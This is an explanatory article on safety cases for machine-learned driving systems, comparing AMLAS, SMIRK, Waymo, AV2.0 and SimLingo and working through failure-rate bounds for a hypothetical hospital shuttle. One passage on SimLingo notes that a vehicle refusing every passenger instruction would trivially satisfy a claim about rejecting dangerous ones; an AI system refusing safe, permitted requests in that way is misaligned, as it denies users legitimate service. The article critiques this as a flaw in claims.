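AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces one part of the written argument. The team determines which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, then turns them into requirements it can measure on a trained model. It specifies and collects data, trains candidate models and chooses one. People who did not develop the model then test it on data the developers have not used. Finally, the team checks the model on the vehicle's hardware and plans how to monitor it in service.

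In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from the vehicle's driving, asking how many stop signs it could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also consider how many signs it will pass and how many camera images will show each one. This leads to three illustrative requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images where one is within 80 m, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

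The 95% requirement can be read in two ways. A car at 50 km/h takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 m, so at ten images a second each sign appears in about 58 images. A detector that misses each sign in two of its 58 images meets the requirement and does no harm. But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every image where they appear, and never finds the twentieth, also detects the sign in 95% of all images. A car that relied on it would drive past one stop sign in 20 without stopping. The requirement should therefore set a limit for each sign as well as for images overall.

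AMLAS next translates the three requirements into a single measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. The team must justify the claim that a model with this score satisfies all three requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

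In the SMIRK safety case, the wording of the requirements becomes weaker at each step. The system must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and the learned component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios. The measurable requirements are 93% accuracy within 80 m and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but they did not derive the figure from an estimate of how many people would be hurt.

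Chen and colleagues replace "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all the requirements", and add a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. This is about as hard to establish as the original claim, because nobody can list everything the vehicle may encounter on a public road.

Waymo's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, so the company does not have to claim that the vehicle handles every situation. Waymo (2023) assesses architectural, behavioural and in-service operational hazards.

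Developers of other AI systems face a similar choice of wording. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that classical safety cases start from a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to compare the system's output with, so they argue that the system is no worse than some baseline. Waymo makes this type of argument when it compares its system with human drivers.

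### How far each claim extends

Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, with clear markings, no other traffic and the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is not designed to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road. It is a driver-assistance system, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

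Within these limits, they could cover the ODD systematically, generating 616 scenarios for each of eight digital figures by varying the walking speed, angle and distance. But the simulator's catalogue also determined who counted as a pedestrian, and it contains no girls or female road workers. "All pedestrians in the ODD" therefore means eight figures, and a claim about them provides little evidence about people on a real country road.

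The stop-sign example has a wider range of conditions. It lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data must include every combination that can occur. When the team in the example finds too few images with heavy rain, it adds synthetic ones. The synthetic images complete the set of combinations, but the team still needs evidence that a detector responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

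The SimLingo case limits its claim to driving in the CARLA simulator with a camera, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Yu and colleagues focus on passengers asking for something dangerous, a hazard that the other cases do not address. They consider instructions in nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They claim both that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is necessary because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

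Yu and colleagues extend ordinary hazard analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the system accepts a suitable instruction. They conclude that the same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the context, so somebody has to label each case. For example, an instruction to reverse is safe only if nobody is behind the vehicle. A claim that the system will reject the instruction when it is unsafe therefore depends on the model perceiving anyone there, and perception remains an unsolved problem.

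### Documents, decisions and test results

Chen and colleagues try to list every topic a safety case should cover. They divide development into three phases (requirements, testing and operation) and split these into 15 activities, such as test planning and incident handling. For each activity, they ask about five factors (people, tools, methods, materials and organisation) and how the team has assessed each one. This gives the safety case at least 150 separate parts.

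Chen and colleagues describe three portions of this structure for AV2.0. The evidence that the right people planned the tests is their résumés, which reviewers check for qualifications and experience. The evidence for the methods of monitoring vehicles in service is documentation that has passed an audit. These portions contain no driving results. The list can remind a team to appoint a qualified test manager, but it covers development activities, and even a complete list of those does not cover every traffic situation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are not enough to support arguments from complex evidence.

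Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the review that precedes a safety-relevant software update, a new operating area or a new vehicle. Reviewers apply twelve criteria because Waymo holds that no single metric or method is enough to evaluate an automated vehicle. They consider whether the system meets its requirements and performs well where it will drive, whether it reduces known risks, and whether monitoring is ready to detect new ones. A steering committee and a safety board help keep the remaining risk within targets set in advance, which the announcement does not give.

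Using several kinds of evidence protects against one misleading metric, and naming the people who decide makes them accountable. But an outsider cannot repeat the decision without the targets and results. Waymo published the criteria before its August 2025 software release, which, by Waymo's account, led vehicles to drive past stopped school buses. If that release went through the review, the criteria did not reveal the problem, which was found only in service. No review can find every fault, so this does not make the process poor, but passing it is weak evidence about situations that nobody tested.

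SMIRK has the most detailed test results of the five. One company led the model's development, and engineers from another tested it on separate images. SMIRK has a novelty detector, a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images of the figures in the training data. If this network reconstructs a newly detected object badly, the system treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. The table gives the results on the verification images.

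| Measure | Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians as a share of all images, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

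The pedestrian detector alone raised too many false alarms. Adding the novelty detector fixed this but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. More than 1% of sequences then had more than one miss, which violates the written requirement that 99% have no more than one. Borg and colleagues count the result as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the results, which is a good argument for open safety cases.

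SMIRK also did worse with pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view, missing 22% of them with both networks running. People who walk into the road often enter the picture from the side, but only 1,031 images in the verification set showed pedestrians there, so the misses hardly affected the averages.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in simulated drives. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. It also passed 25 variants with slightly altered numbers and never braked for a cone, cube or other shape. Even if the 50 pedestrian drives were a random sample, 50 correct decisions to brake would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

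### What the cases assume about training data

AMLAS claims only that the data requirements are sufficient to ensure that "it is possible to develop" a model that meets the safety requirements. A team can support this claim with expert review and statistical analysis, but the claim is weak because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective as another open question.

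In their example, the vehicle will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on UK roads. The dataset then satisfies the written rule about signs, but its scenes still show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on that side too. Whether this matters depends on what the model has learned about where signs appear.

SMIRK's data have a similar gap between the written requirement and the training set. The full dataset includes all eight figures, and 12.5% of them are children, close to the 12% share of children and young people in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents. But Borg and colleagues sensibly used different figures for development and testing to check generalisation, so the model trained on only two men and one woman. The full dataset therefore met a requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the training set did not.

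The verification set contained three other figures that the networks had not trained on. The pedestrian detector performed well on all three at ordinary distances. The novelty detector treated them very differently.

| Figure | Correct detections before the novelty check | Rejected as unfamiliar | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
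| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the 2,762 rejected detections. An audit of the training data would have shown that all three figures were missing, but not that the novelty detector would reject one of them about 200 times as often as another. The developers' own tests did not reveal the problem either, because the novelty detector rejected only 20 of about 101,000 correct detections within 80 m on their internal images, which showed two further figures.

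The practical effect may be larger than 3.8%. Once SMIRK rejects an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it in all later images, so one bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK braked for construction workers in the simulated drives, but there were too few drives to measure a rate.

It is reasonable for SMIRK to miss more pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms because the car has a driver. According to the hazard analysis, the driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking caused by a false alarm. A driverless shuttle has nobody to brake for a missed pedestrian, so its safety case could not reuse this trade-off, even with the same network and the same test results.

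The size of the verification set can also mislead, because its more than 200,000 pictures of pedestrians show only three different figures. The pictures provide good evidence about those three at many distances and angles, but they include only three examples of how people look.

For AV2.0, Chen and colleagues assess the data with OASISS, a method that scores training and testing datasets against the ODD. A score is easier to compare and audit than a general statement that the data are adequate. But if the ODD doesn't include clothing as an attribute, a dataset could cover every attribute and still contain no construction workers.

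### Writing doubts into the argument

A conventional safety case presents reasons to believe a claim. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, also records reasons to doubt it. As Chen and colleagues explain, the writer adds "defeaters", specific ways a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. The team has to refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Side claims justify the steps of the argument, for example by explaining why meeting the requirements would make the vehicle safe.

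In SMIRK, the claim that the data are sufficient could carry the defeater "the novelty detector rejects people who are dressed differently from the figures in the training data". The verification results support this doubt. The team could add construction workers to the data, but retraining would create a new release with possible side effects. The team could also make the detector more tolerant, which would probably let more false detections through, or accept the 3.8% and report it beside the overall result.

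Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory, which weighs evidence by how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 95% of teams with a safe policy have a qualified test manager, and so do 90% of teams with an unsafe one. If a reviewer initially gave the policy a 50% chance of being safe, the manager's résumé would raise that to only 51%. But 1,000 randomly drawn encounters without a failure are about 8,500 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at a rate of 1%. This comparison helps a reviewer see which of 150 documents matter.

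Yu and colleagues' procedure for SimLingo searches the system's documentation for evidence to support each goal at the bottom of the argument. Unsupported goals can show what is missing. But a search for support is less likely to find counterexamples than a deliberate attempt to refute the goal, so the two approaches would work better together.

Defeaters cover only the doubts someone has raised. Before the verification tests, a reviewer could have asked about construction workers, but might just as easily have asked about the child or the businesswoman, who turned out to be much less of a problem. Chen and colleagues also say that it is still difficult to measure confidence, manage residual doubts and avoid confirmation bias with Assurance 2.0. The method aims for confidence that no credible new information would overturn. That standard is probably too high for a learned policy on public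 roads, since one new type of pedestrian can reveal an unknown weakness. A more realistic use of the method is to attach a measured rate to each known doubt and state which events in service would reopen it.

### What regulators ask for

The draft UN guidance accompanying Regulation No. 185 would give approval authorities a common format for comparing safety cases, but someone would still have to judge whether 93% accuracy, or any other threshold, is good enough.

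A separate proposal in the UN talks concerns assessing AI datasets. It would help because an authority that sees only test results does not know which groups of people or types of road the developer left out of training. For SMIRK, a dataset assessment could have revealed that the construction worker was missing and suggested an extra test. It could not have replaced that test, as the results for the three unfamiliar figures show. Assessors would also need to see how the data was split between training and testing, since figures for the whole dataset can hide gaps in the training part.

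Japan's 2026 review of end-to-end systems found that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to them. This is plausible because requirements such as not causing a collision concern the vehicle's behaviour, whether or not it has a separate perception module. The review also proposed further work on explainability and on finding the root causes of failures.

The root cause of a failure determines where else it could occur. Suppose the hospital shuttle fails to stop once in 3,000 test encounters. If engineers find that low sun on one stretch of road was the cause, they can suspend service there at certain hours and test the rest of the loop separately. If they can't find the cause, they have to assume the failure could happen anywhere, and the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

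A driving model's explanation of an action may not identify what caused it. SimLingo can generate comments on the driving scene, and Yu and colleagues say that such explanations increase passengers' sense of safety. If the generated explanation is that the car is braking for a pedestrian, engineers can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and check whether the car still brakes. Regulators could reasonably ask for such tests before they accept a generated explanation as evidence.

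### A claim for the hospital shuttle

The following claim uses invented numbers but could be defended if the evidence existed.

> With 95% confidence, Release 12 fails to stop in time in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian who steps into its path at least 18 m ahead on a dry road, or 21 m on a wet one. This claim applies to the operator's current type of shuttle, with its present sensors and remote support. It covers driving on the 6 km loop at up to 40 km/h, between sunrise and sunset, without snow or ice and in rain of up to 5 mm an hour, with the mix of people, places and traffic in the operator's log for the past twelve months.

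The distance for a wet road assumes braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The claim does not cover a pedestrian who steps out closer than that. That case needs a separate claim, for example about how much the shuttle slows before impact. Each part of the claim's wording needs its own support.

| Part of the claim | What the team has to provide | What would end or weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Release 12 and the type of shuttle | A record of the exact weights, code, sensors and remote support | A change to any of them, until the team has justified or repeated the tests |
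| Loop, speed, weather and light | A route survey, and tests that the shuttle stays within these limits | The shuttle fails to notice heavy rain or ice |
| Mix of encounters | A log that includes encounters in which nothing went wrong | A new school or bus stop changes who crosses the road |
| At most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, drawn to match the log | A single failure raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000 |
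| Separation from training | Proof that nobody used the test encounters to train or select the model | Test recordings turn up in the training data |
| Known doubts | A list of defeaters, each with a measured rate or a reason for accepting it | An incident or a test reveals a new one |

If the team draws the test encounters properly, the bound holds whether the training data were good or bad, so the claim does not assume that the data were sufficient. The team should still document the data, because gaps can help it decide where to test more and which doubts to record. If some of the 3,000 encounters are simulated, the team also has to show how well the simulator predicts failures on a track or on the loop.

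It is difficult to make the tests independent. A team could run 3,000 track tests in 60 days, but if it used only ten dummies and the result depended entirely on the dummy, it would have ten independent observations. Ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The tests therefore need many people or realistic dummies that vary in clothing, size and way of moving, as well as many places and lighting conditions.

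The safety case also needs separate claims for groups such as children, wheelchair users and people in work clothes. With 300 successful encounters for one group, the team can claim a failure rate of at most 1% for that group, ten times the overall bound. The team should state this weaker figure or run more tests.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the risk is tolerable. If one shuttle has 20 such encounters a year, the bound allows one failure to stop in 50 years. Ten shuttles on the same loop could have one every five years, with the same policy and test results. The safety case therefore has to state the fleet size and compare the expected harm with that from a human-driven bus on the same route. It should also name the people who accept the remaining risk and give their reasons.
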